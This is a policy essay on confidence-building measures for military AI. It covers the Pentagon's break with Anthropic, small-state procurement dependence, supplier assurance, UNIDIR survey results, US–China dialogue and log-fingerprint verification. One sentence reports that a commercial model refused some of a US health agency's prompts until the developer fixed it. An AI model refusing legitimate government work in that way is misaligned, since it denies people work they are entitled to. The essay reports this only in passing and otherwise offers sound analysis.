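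By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved to other models, according to the BBC report *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), published in Prensa Libre. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of December 2026 the case is still open and the label under the 2018 law still applies. Other parts of the government have been friendlier to Anthropic. White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model in April, and in September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official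 reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

A different contract might have eased some of the distrust. It could have let the Pentagon keep a tested version of Claude for a fixed period and required notice of any change in what the model refuses. An inspector with security clearance could have checked whether anyone was using Claude for the two prohibited purposes and reported only yes or no. These measures would have addressed the Pentagon's fear of sudden refusals and Anthropic's fear of uses it could not see, but they would not have decided who sets the limits.

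The dispute may also make other suppliers less candid. An armed force needs developers to tell it what their models cannot safely do, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its government business after raising such concerns has a reason to keep quiet.

### A state that cannot test what it buys

The Pentagon could at least run its own tests on each new version of Claude. Many governments, probably including some of the small island states in UNIDIR's regional findings, lack the staff or data to do this. The confidentiality terms that Afina and Mannsperger describe can also keep outside researchers from testing the systems for them.

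Suppose a small coastal state buys software that picks out smugglers' boats from radar and camera data. The vendor says the software detects 90 per cent of them. In the first year the coastguard learns of 20 smuggling boats, 15 of which the software had flagged. That is 75 per cent, but with so few boats the true rate could plausibly be between 51 and 91 per cent, so the vendor's claim might be accurate or the software might miss nearly half the boats.

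If five neighbours with similar waters pooled their records and found that the software had flagged 75 boats out of 100, the plausible range would narrow to between 65 and 83 per cent. They could then tell the vendor that its figure does not hold in their region. But a confidentiality clause that covers performance data could forbid them to compare notes. (Even the pooled figure would probably flatter the software, because nobody counts the smugglers that both the software and the coastguard missed.)

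Irma Argüello, who chairs the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, warns in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026) that a state may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency". She also warns that the vendor's home government might use sanctions or export controls to cut off a foreign customer. She developed the brief from remarks she made at UN talks in Geneva in June 2026.

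The Anthropic dispute suggests how disruptive a sudden break with a supplier can be. Several American agencies blocked Claude within days of Trump's order. The Pentagon had other American suppliers but still took about seven months to finish switching. Part of the difficulty was that Maven contained prompts and workflows that Palantir had built with Claude, as Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March. Switching would be much harder for a coastguard with two engineers.

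### Five questions before signing

Argüello proposes five questions that a government should be able to answer before it signs a contract. Applied to the Pentagon's purchase and to the invented coastal state, they might produce these answers:

| Argüello's question, shortened | The Pentagon and Claude | The coastal state |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls updates and remote access? | The Pentagon controlled deployed models, and Anthropic trained the next version | The vendor, through a remote connection |
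| Which laws and governments bind the provider? | American ones, which the buyer can influence | Foreign ones, which it cannot |
| Can the state audit, test and explain the system? | It could test, but not fully explain | It has only the vendor's report |
| What happens after an incident or misuse? | Anthropic could not see prompts, so it relied on the Pentagon to report misuse | The contract does not say |
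| Can the state leave without losing a capability? | Yes, after months of work | Perhaps not, if the vendor keeps the data format secret |

The questions take little effort to ask, and a blank answer is informative. They also cover much more than accuracy, which is probably all a buyer would ask about after watching a sales demonstration. But they mostly protect the buyer. Only the question about incidents and misuse relates to how the buyer itself might behave, so a government could answer all five and still be surprised when a developer objects to how it uses the product.

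A small state may also be unable to make a vendor give good answers. Argüello therefore recommends model contract clauses and shared legal and technical toolkits. A vendor would find it harder to ignore several small states demanding the same clause than one. She also wants states to learn how to evaluate and supervise such systems before they receive help acquiring sensitive ones. That order is sensible, but a government facing armed smugglers off its coast may not be willing to wait.

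She advises that a state retiring a system should delete data, revoke passwords, retire hardware and prevent anyone from reusing the model. The coastguard can do most of this on its own machines, but it must take the vendor's word that copies held abroad have been deleted. A contract can at least require the vendor to certify the deletion and pay a penalty if the data turns up later.

### What companies can offer

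Supplier assurance is the evidence that a company gives a customer about its product and itself. For instance, a digital fingerprint can prove that the model a ministry installs is the same one that an independent laboratory tested, but not that the laboratory ran the right tests. Vetting can also be too narrow. After 18 months of vetting and several security approvals, the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026. The vetting covered security but not what would happen if the two sides disagreed about permitted uses.

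UNIDIR's planned framework for industry conduct could fill some of this gap if it covered permitted uses, notice of changes and the right to publish test results. Small buyers would gain most, since they could cite it in negotiations. It would probably have less effect on a buyer as powerful as the Pentagon.

The fullest set of proposals for companies comes from a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held for AI companies, officials, academics and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, list the results, which include crisis hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks and tabletop exercises. Three others bear directly on procurement:

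- System cards, in which a developer describes a system's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards.
- Shared datasets and evaluations, so that different developers and buyers can run the same tests.
- Joint red-teaming, in which people from several organisations attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The proceedings argue that safety research is largely separate from performance research, so competitors can share their safety research without giving away their performance research. This seems right for a test of whether a model invents facts, but it is less convincing for military systems, because an enemy could exploit weaknesses that the shared research reveals.

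Companies have adopted system cards more widely than the other measures. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 before the proceedings appeared, and leading developers now routinely publish them with major models. Shared evaluation is less common, although OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Developers also bring in outside red teams, but usually set the terms themselves. The planned US–China incident channel is the closest government measure to a crisis hotline.

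Most of this concerns commercial products, and a military customer may receive something different. Claude Gov had looser terms of use than the public version, and its monitoring software could record risky prompts but not intervene. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A buyer who relied on the card for one version could be wrong about how the other would respond. Armed forces could ask for a separate card for the version they receive and keep the sensitive parts secret.

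### Why a rival may not be reassured

All these measures are meant to satisfy the customer, whose interests may conflict with a rival's. If a developer promises the Pentagon that its model will never refuse a lawful order in combat, the promise reassures the Pentagon but gives Beijing another reason to worry. Proof that a targeting model works in fog has the same effect.

Anthropic's restrictions would have done little to reassure a foreign government either. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare mattered more to foreign soldiers, but it existed only in a contract that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and the Pentagon could switch to another supplier. A rival might also conclude from the dispute that the United States intends to let language models choose whom to kill. The Pentagon's stated reason, that no supplier should have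 a veto, is just as consistent with having no such plan, but a suspicious government has little reason to assume there is none.

A published system card is slightly more useful to a rival, because anyone can read it. But it only describes what a model does in tests. The company cannot vouch for what a government intends to do with the model, particularly if the company cannot see the prompts.

Importing states face the same problem with their neighbours. Suppose the coastal state buys its surveillance software from a great power that its neighbour distrusts. The vendor promises round-the-clock remote support, which reassures the coastguard because it has only two engineers. The neighbour may worry that this support lets the great power watch every ship along the coast.

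## Matching measures to the distrust found

To choose measures from a record of doubts, like the one for the border between India and China, analysts can ask what the people who hold each doubt would have to see before they behaved differently, and who could show it to them. They should also ask whether a state with bad intentions could show the same thing just as easily.

CBMs are steps between states, so they cannot address many of the doubts. Only two of the six doubts in the border record were between the two governments: that the other side's drones might carry weapons later, and that its army might use an alert as a pretext for an incursion. A commander who suspects that the testers did not test in snow needs a better report from his own side.

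The doubt about a pretext illustrates how to use the questions. Before an armed patrol approaches, soldiers want to know that it is only checking a sighting, and the other post could call to tell them. But an army planning an incursion could make the same call. The caller should therefore also say how many soldiers are coming and where they will turn back, so that the soldiers watching can check both details against what the patrol does.

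### UNIDIR's three families of measures

In her 2024 report for UNIDIR, Puscas sorted existing CBMs for cyberspace, outer space, biological weapons and European armies into transparency, cooperation and constraint measures. The first two types involve taking certain actions, while the third involves avoiding certain actions.

| Family | What states do | Existing example | Doubt it can answer | What it leaves untouched |
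|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Exchange information, give notice of risky activities, host visits | Notice of a spacecraft manoeuvre that could endanger other objects | Is this activity routine? | Whether the information is complete |
| Cooperation | Name contact points, consult each other, train officials | National contact points for cyber incidents | Whom do we ask, and do we mean the same thing? | What the other state intends |
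| Constraint | Limit an activity or a capability | Limits on how often European states may hold very large exercises | Will they do what we fear most? | Accidents, and whatever falls just outside the limit |

States have agreed on constraint measures less often than on the other two families, and mostly in pairs or within a region. The families overlap, since a promise to announce troop movements implies a promise not to move troops unannounced, but Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if restraint is explicit in its wording.

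Transparency measures depend on accurate reporting, which the Biological Weapons Convention has struggled to get. Its members are supposed to submit forms every year about their laboratories and research, but many do not. Some submitted forms contain mistakes because officials are short of time or agencies fail to coordinate. A defence ministry that had to list its uses of AI could easily make similar mistakes, and a rival might take an omission for concealment.

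### What states told UNIDIR

Puscas also drew up ten possible CBMs for AI and 16 ways to carry them out. At a closed workshop in late May 2024, delegates from selected states in every UN regional group scored each one from 1 (none) to 4 (high), first for political acceptability and then for expected impact.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
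| Share best practices on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Fund training for legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Hold talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hold talks between militaries on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
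| Support civilian research on AI safety at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Promote Track II exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Agree on principles or limits for specific applications | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Share best practices for testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Strengthen national controls against proliferation and misuse | 3.3 | 3.3 |
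| Convene experts on AI risks in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Across all 16 options, the average scores for acceptability and impact were almost identical, at about 3.2. The most acceptable option, a national strategy, ranked in the middle for impact. Delegates expected the most impact from measures for specific applications, but rated them slightly less acceptable than average. Puscas suggests they were less acceptable because they could lead to a politically binding document. Talks between militaries scored well on both measures, perhaps because they commit participants only to talking.

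Delegates were also more willing to fund training for other countries' legal reviewers than to publish information about their own reviews. Some worried that a new UN group would duplicate existing talks or overstretch small delegations. Some states want a treaty on autonomous weapons and may fear that the voluntary code of conduct would weaken their case.

These results should carry little weight in choosing between two options. The gap between acceptability and impact never exceeds half a point, Puscas does not say how many delegates voted, and she presents the results as illustrative. The delegates also scored impact in general, without a particular doubt in mind. A national strategy may help a neighbour that knows nothing about a country's plans for AI, but it would do nothing for Country B after the strike on its port. Scores would be more informative if delegates gave them for a specific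 case, such as the frigate and the uncrewed vessel. One point made at the workshop supports this approach, namely that a clear understanding of specific use cases makes it easier to start talking about CBMs.

### Kahl's eight proposals

In his November 2025 reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl suggested eight steps for the United States and China. He wanted "no-regrets" measures because he thinks verifiable agreements on how the two militaries deploy AI may be too difficult. He does not work through a case for each step, but most of the steps fit a case from the earlier sections.

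| Kahl's proposal | A case it fits | What it would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| A shared classification of AI failures and incidents | The drone and the camera mast | Which kind of failure has occurred |
| Shared definitions of dangerous actions, both deliberate and accidental | The port exchange | How each side classifies its own conduct |
| An exchange of testing principles and processes, but not code | A rival's missile warning software | Whether the software passed |
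| Notice of AI-enabled exercises, with safety lessons afterwards | A drone swarm near a border | Activity outside exercises |
| Standard procedures for communicating about unintended effects | The port exchange | Whether the message is true |
| Protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes | A forged apology during a crisis | Lies told by real officials |
| Human authorisation for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | The frigate and the uncrewed vessel | Collisions |
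| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with NC3 | Warning screens that go blank | Interference without AI |

Three of the eight include a promise to hold back, which fits Puscas's observation that constraints are more common between pairs of states. The rule on human authorisation covers only the use of weapons, so Country A would have kept its promise even if a steering fault had made the uncrewed vessel ram the frigate. Read literally, the rule is also very broad, because it covers the guns on many warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

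Protecting official channels may be the easiest of the eight measures to agree on. Neither government would use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications, and both would agree in advance on how to verify a text or a voice. This would reveal nothing about either side's weapons, and both sides need to know whether a call from the other's defence minister is real.

### Exchanging test practice

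Kahl's proposal on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) covers AI in surveillance, command and weapons. Each government might explain who approves a test, which conditions the testers must include, and what kind of software update requires a new test. This would address the fear American officials expressed in the nuclear exercise that a rival in a hurry will skip its tests.

But a written process shows only what staff are supposed to do. The audit of Pentagon projects suggests that even an honest government might send a rival a procedure that some of its own projects do not follow. The exchange would be more convincing if engineers from both sides could question each other about the procedure.

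The value of the exchange also depends on the use case. If American advice helps Chinese engineers find a fault that two warning sensors share, both countries are safer. But advice that helps them find out why a targeting model misses camouflaged vehicles would improve a weapon that China might use against the United States. Governments should therefore start with warning systems and collision avoidance, where each side wants the other's software to work.

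Nicolò Miotto, who works at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), is sceptical about transparency on software. Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that states will not admit the limits of their systems to an adversary, and that nobody is sure how to test such systems well. These are strong objections to sharing results, but they matter less if the two sides share only methods. The United Nations' interim report *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) includes common standards for testing and evaluation in a possible set of CBMs for AI.

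### The Vienna Document as a template

Miotto would instead borrow from the Vienna Document, a set of CBMs that the 57 OSCE states have adopted. It is politically but not legally binding. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, members exchange data on their forces every year and give notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. They must invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state worried about another's military activity can ask for an explanation, and then a meeting.

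These rules work because troops and tanks are easy to count. A satellite can photograph 250 tanks, and that count will still be accurate next week. Software has no comparable unit, so one government might count a swarm of 200 drones as a single AI system and another as 200. An army can also copy a program to all its drones in an afternoon, or change their behaviour with an update that leaves them looking the same.

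Miotto proposes that states describe the hardware and its purpose. If a state sends an AI-equipped surveillance drone to its border, he argues, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about whether the software works. States would share their AI budgets, research plans and doctrines, and report dangerous incidents through existing contact points. They would also show each other new AI-equipped weapons, as the Vienna Document already requires for major new weapons, without revealing any code. He leaves out observing exercises because states would probably find it too intrusive.

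This is a sensible way around secrecy, but describing hardware and purpose is not always enough. Miotto himself imagines a drone that strays into a rival's airspace because its navigation fails, and the rival would care a great deal whether the software works. Two identical drones may also behave very differently if one follows a fixed route and the other chooses where to search. A useful description would therefore include what the drone will do, at least in situations a neighbour might witness.

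The Vienna Document also shows how confidence-building measures can fall short. It mainly covers ground forces, so it would miss the frigate, the port exchange and nuclear warning. Many states have refused inspections since 2020, citing the pandemic, although members kept exchanging data electronically after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to the wiki article *Vienna Document*, full updates to the rules stopped after war broke out between Russia and Ukraine in 2014. The Arms Control Association reports that many states tried to use the procedure for requesting an explanation when Russia massed forces near Ukraine in April 2021, and again that December.

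These attempts did not prevent the invasion, and no CBM could have been expected to. Asking can still be useful, because a government with nothing to hide has good reason to answer fully.

### Drafting notice of a drone-swarm exercise

Kahl's proposal for notice of exercises comes closest to the Vienna model. Suppose Country C wants to fly a swarm of surveillance drones near its border with Country D, and the two have agreed to announce such exercises in advance.

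They first need to decide which exercises require notice. If the rule covers "AI-enabled" exercises, Country C can avoid it by never classifying an exercise that way. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes a duty to give notice of certain offensive operations, concedes that a government can escape such a duty by declining to make the finding that triggers it. A better trigger would be something Country D can see, such as more than 100 drones in the air within 100 kilometres of the border. Country C could still fly two groups of 90 and call them separate exercises, so the rule should count all the drones flown in that zone on the same day together.

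A notice might then look like this:

| Field | Draft entry (all details invented) | What a worried neighbour learns | What a hostile neighbour gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 to 7 May, 08.00 to 18.00 | A launch at midnight is not part of the exercise | A time to position its sensors |
| Area | A marked zone at least 60 km from the border | Radar can show whether the drones stay inside | A place to point its sensors |
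| Craft | Up to 200 small drones that can fly 40 km | None of them can reach the border | The rough size of the swarm |
| Payload | Cameras only | The drones are not meant to attack | Drones that are safe to approach or seize |
| Role of software | The drones divide the search area among themselves, and no drone may leave the zone | Sudden changes of direction are normal | A hint about tactics |
| Lost link | A drone that loses contact lands within two minutes | A falling drone is probably not an attack | A way to bring the swarm down by jamming |
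| Contact | A duty officer who can stop the exercise | Whom to call about a stray | A person to mislead or distract |
| Report | Strays and safety lessons, within 30 days | Whether Country C admits its faults | A list of weaknesses |

The entries for time, area and craft reveal little that a hostile neighbour with radar would not learn on the day. They are also the most reassuring. If the drones can fly only 40 kilometres and start 60 kilometres away, Country D knows that they cannot reach it, whatever Country C intends. If larger aircraft take off instead, Country D will know that the notice was false. The payload entry is much less reassuring, because Country D probably cannot see what a small drone carries.

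The lost-link entry is the most dangerous one for Country C to share, because it could help an enemy defeat the swarm in a war. Country C could use a special setting for exercises and state in the notice that the wartime setting may differ. Country D would still know how to interpret a falling drone in May. In the report afterwards, Country C could give the number of strays and say whether engineers have found the cause, without describing the fault.

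In Country C's notice, "up to 200" is better than "200", because an honest change of plan would otherwise look like a lie. If an update changes how the drones behave after the notice has gone out, Country C should send a correction. If the exercise is meant to surprise Country C's own troops, Country C could still inform Country D shortly beforehand.

A notice can also help an attacker. If Country D relaxes whenever one arrives, an announced exercise would be a good moment for Country C to attack. Country D should keep watching and check whether the activity on its radar matches the notice.

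Sun Chenghao, another of Sisson's respondents, suggests giving advance notice of deployments as well. That would be riskier than giving notice of exercises, because a deployment may last for months rather than a few days, and a hostile neighbour could use the notice to plan around the drones or destroy them.

### Measures for the five cases

The same reasoning produces quite different measures for the five cases.

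| Case | Doubt | Who holds it | Measure | What it reveals | How a state or company could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning | A false alarm in the rival's capital could lead to a launch | Each nuclear-armed government | Exchange methods for finding errors that two sensors share | What testers look for, but not what they find | Describe tests that nobody runs |
| Cyber operations | Somebody may have ordered the strike on the port | The government whose port stopped | A message through an incident channel, with technical details for the repair | How the software works | Call an ordered attack an accident |
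| Uncrewed vehicles | The vessel may not turn away | The frigate's captain | Agreed distances and a signal for lost control, as part of an autonomous incidents agreement | How the vessel avoids ships | Approach repeatedly to push it out of the area |
| Target recommendation | Officers may approve targets at a glance | Allies who share the target list | Inspection of a random sample of decision logs | The age of images, and which warnings officers dismissed | Leave the worst cases out of the logs |
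| Procurement, for the buyer | The vendor may change or withdraw the software | The coastal state | A contract that requires notice of changes and allows buyers to share results | How far the buyer depends on the vendor | Bury an important change in a long notice |
| Procurement, for the neighbour | A great power may watch the coast through remote support | The coastal state's neighbour | A declaration of who can see the data | Who has access, and for what purpose | Omit a subcontractor |

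The table includes the buyer's contract even though it is not a CBM in the usual sense, since one of the parties is a company. The doubt is just as real, and the same sale can produce doubts that need quite different remedies. For example, a clause that satisfies the coastguard may do nothing to reassure the neighbour.

Some measures need more goodwill than others. The United Nations report distinguishes measures that build trust, which often require sustained political effort, from those that build confidence, which can work even when trust is low. An agreed distance between ships builds confidence because a captain can see whether the other ship keeps to it. Log inspection needs far more goodwill, so the table lists it for allies but not for adversaries.

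### When the measure does not fit the doubt

After the port exchange, Country B wants to know whether Country A's software may still strike computers abroad. A rule that a person must approve every such action would address this concern better than a statement of Country A's principles for responsible AI, though governments often publish principles when others doubt their conduct. Puscas similarly says that national AI strategies do not in themselves build trust between adversaries or explain how states would handle an incident.

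A state may also reveal a capability when that capability is what its rival fears. Suppose Country C invites officers from Country D to watch its swarm find 50 hidden vehicles in ten minutes. Officers who had feared a swarm that could find 500 may be relieved, but officers who had thought the drones could barely fly will probably ask for more jammers. The demonstrations of new weapons that Miotto discusses carry this risk. Xiao Qian, the third respondent to Sisson, sees much of the US–China competition in AI as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe.

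A rival that fears the capability itself needs a reason to believe that the state will not use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could show adversaries that it would not threaten their existence even if it had AI powerful enough to overwhelm them. It suggests that an agreement among several countries may allow stronger restraint than one country can offer alone. In the swarm case, Country C could show a modest form of restraint by keeping drones that can reach the border out of the border zone. Because Country C would be giving up something useful, this promise would be a greater sacrifice than a demonstration, but also more convincing.

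Constraints can also be the wrong measure. A ban on arming surveillance drones would reassure a neighbour that fears an attack, but it would not stop a drone with faulty navigation from crossing the border. The neighbour would still need a way to recognise a stray drone and someone to call about it.

Finally, information may not reach the person who needs it. A notice that stays in Country D's foreign ministry does not help the radar operator who sees 200 drones take off. The frigate's captain needs to know the agreed distances and signals before he leaves port.

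## Taking the findings into government talks and checking the results

Experts can work out that a frigate's captain needs to know a minimum distance, but only governments can agree on one, so the experts' findings have to reach officials. One route between the United States and China is the unofficial Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since October 2019.

### How expert talks reach governments

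The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that in the first five years, two foundations paid for the talks and the teams met regularly in neutral countries. The teams kept a low profile, partly to help the two governments gain enough confidence to discuss the subject directly.

By early 2024 the teams had reached three understandings on weapons. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. These weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Humans should keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

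Experts can discuss an invented case such as the port exchange without committing their governments to anything. Officials may then read the results, question the participants or join outside experts in a "Track 1.5" meeting. Sun Chenghao sees both expert-only and Track 1.5 meetings as ways to build expertise and consensus gradually. Because a minister will not read a table of 20 doubts, a useful summary would describe one event, the doubt it raises, the proposed measure and the office that would run it.

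### Did the dialogue lead to official agreement?

Afina and Mannsperger give Track II talks part of the credit for the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. The timing fits, since the experts in those talks had reached the same understanding by early 2024, before the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May and the leaders made their statement in November.

But the timing does not show that the experts caused the agreement. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Neither leader apparently wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise required little concession from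 them. The official talks in Geneva might also have produced the agreement without the experts. The influence could even have run the other way, with the experts settling on a point they knew their governments would accept.

Agreement among experts may not be enough to produce agreement between governments. The experts' other two understandings covered the laws of war and human oversight of other weapons, but the leaders made no specific commitments on either. Their only specific commitment on military AI concerned nuclear weapons, where both governments already had strong reasons of their own to agree.

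A later similarity is just as hard to interpret. Kahl, a member of the American team, proposed exchanging testing principles for military AI. A year later, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Bessent seems to have meant the general models that companies sell, not military AI.

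The dialogue probably helped a little by showing officials that informed people on both sides could accept a certain sentence. Historians would need drafts, or testimony from officials who used the experts' work, to establish that it did more.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The official talks resumed in three steps, each at a meeting between Trump and Xi.

| Meeting | What they agreed | What it commits them to | What remains unclear |
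|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To launch a dialogue between the governments on AI | Holding talks | Whether the talks cover military AI |
| September, Washington | To hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up an incident channel | Meeting by November and creating the channel | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| November, Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Keeping a human involved in at least "major" military actions | What "major" and "involved" mean, and how anyone would check |

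The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said that working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel limit neither country's AI and have no means of enforcement or verification, so she judges them as CBMs rather than arms control. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

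The November understanding goes further, but the evidence for it is thin. Its wording comes from a television interview Bessent gave after returning from Shenzhen, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The two leaders also agreed to a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

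Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Use cases can show how the two versions would differ in practice.

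| Case | Under "any military decisions" | Under "no major military operation" |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive software disables a foreign port's server by itself | Broken | Kept, if one server is not "major" |
| An uncrewed vessel chooses to approach a frigate | Broken, unless following a human's orders counts as involvement | Probably kept |
| An officer approves an AI-recommended target at a glance | Kept | Kept |
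| A president orders a nuclear launch after reading an AI summary | Kept | Kept |

The last two rows are more worrying because a human can be involved without exercising any judgement. American and Chinese officials could fill in this table separately and then compare answers. If one side wrote "kept" where the other wrote "broken", they would find the disagreement before an accident revealed it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where the two sides could clarify the wording.

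### REAIM and the United Nations

Most governments take no part in these bilateral talks, so they have to raise their own cases elsewhere, such as at REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action, which invites states to share case studies.

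At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration. The United States and China refused. Nine months later, by Bessent's account, they agreed with each other on a rather similar idea about human involvement. Trump may simply dislike multilateral rules. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a promise to one rival also differs from a declaration to 84 other countries, because each side gets something specific in return.

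The invitation to share case studies may be more useful than another list of principles, but a defence ministry will prefer to share a case in which its system worked. Few governments will volunteer the most instructive cases, in which a system failed. Invented cases avoid some of the embarrassment. For instance, a small state could describe a coastguard whose vendor withdraws support, without naming a real vendor or admitting that it depends on one.

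The UN offers a broader forum than a US–China dialogue. More countries can speak there, and outside experts can raise problems, such as dependence on foreign suppliers, that matter little to a superpower. General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, where Irma Argüello made the remarks that her five questions for buyers come from. But such exchanges are not binding, and any follow-up depends on what member states are willing to take up. A sensible follow-up would be for officials from several regions to work through the same case. If African and European officials examined the same surveillance drone, they could see which doubts they share and which come from local conditions.

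### Why compliance is hard to check

An inspector would have to determine which software is military and which drones or satellites contain AI, the two parts of Kahl's problem of telling systems apart. The second question will become less useful as AI spreads, because almost every system will contain it.

Many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so Sun thinks that trying to separate the two may be impractical or even counterproductive. He would rather help governments judge in real time whether an activation signal is a fault or a hostile act.

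More access would help inspectors, but it could also help a rival to spy. Afina and Mannsperger argue that rivals will not allow intrusive inspections without some trust. The countries that most need checks are therefore the least likely to allow them.

Some technical methods could reduce how much a state has to reveal. One could help with the port exchange, where Country B might suspect that Country A had forged its logs:

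1. Every minute, Country A's system calculates a digital fingerprint of each new log entry. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry, and nobody can work backwards from it to the contents.
2. The system sends the fingerprints to Country B, which learns nothing about the operation from them.
3. After an incident, Country A shows Country B the relevant entries.
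4. Country B calculates the fingerprints again and compares them with the ones it already holds.

If they match, Country B knows that Country A did not rewrite the entries after the incident. But the entries could have been false from the start. For example, an officer could have ordered the attack by telephone while the software recorded an automatic response.

The same method would allow spot checks. Suppose a country promises that a person will approve every action its software takes abroad, but the software acts without approval in 5 per cent of cases. If the other country opens 50 randomly chosen entries, it has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The first country would reveal only those 50 entries, although they might contain more than it wanted to show.

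For more sensitive material, a sealed computer could examine the log and report only "yes" or "no". Nuclear inspectors have experimented with similar devices meant to confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Both sides would have to trust the computer, so they would probably need to build it together.

Sun wants crisis channels to include technical ways to distinguish a genuine failure from a deliberate act. Fingerprinted logs could be one of them. They would help an honest government more than they would catch a dishonest one, but a large part of the problem in the border and cyber cases is that an honest government has no way to support its account.

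Other proposals rely on counting advanced chips in large data centres. This might help verify a limit on training very large models, but a small drone can run its software on much less powerful hardware, and nobody could count all such hardware.

### The security dilemma

Xiao Qian traces much of the distrust to the security dilemma, which neither better logs nor better software would change. The political scientist John Herz set out the idea in 1950. Because no authority above states can protect them, each one arms itself. Others cannot be sure why, so they arm as well.

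Xiao finds the same pattern in AI. No binding treaty governs the technology, and the United States has responded to China's rise with export controls and investment screening in the name of national security. Beijing sees these steps as an attempt to contain China. Xiao concludes that any US–China confidence-building measure on AI requires efforts to move beyond the dilemma, and that rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path.

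If she is right, case work may deal only with symptoms. Country C could answer every question about its drone swarm, and Country D would still fear the swarm because it makes Country C stronger. Sun largely agrees, arguing that even the best classification of failures will not ensure stability without political trust and legal norms.

Kahl recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and limited their own arsenals while they remained bitter rivals. Lonergan also draws on the Cold War, and regards its experience with confidence-building measures as some guide to what the US–China measures could do. Two governments can both want to keep an accident from escalating without settling their rivalry. Lonergan cautions, however, that the geopolitical setting and the nature of AI have both changed, which creates new difficulties as well as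 opportunities.

Results are hard to check partly because much of what matters in AI is harder to observe than the distance between ships. The Cold War record is also hard to interpret, because a measure adopted while relations are improving, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was, may get credit for calm that had other causes.

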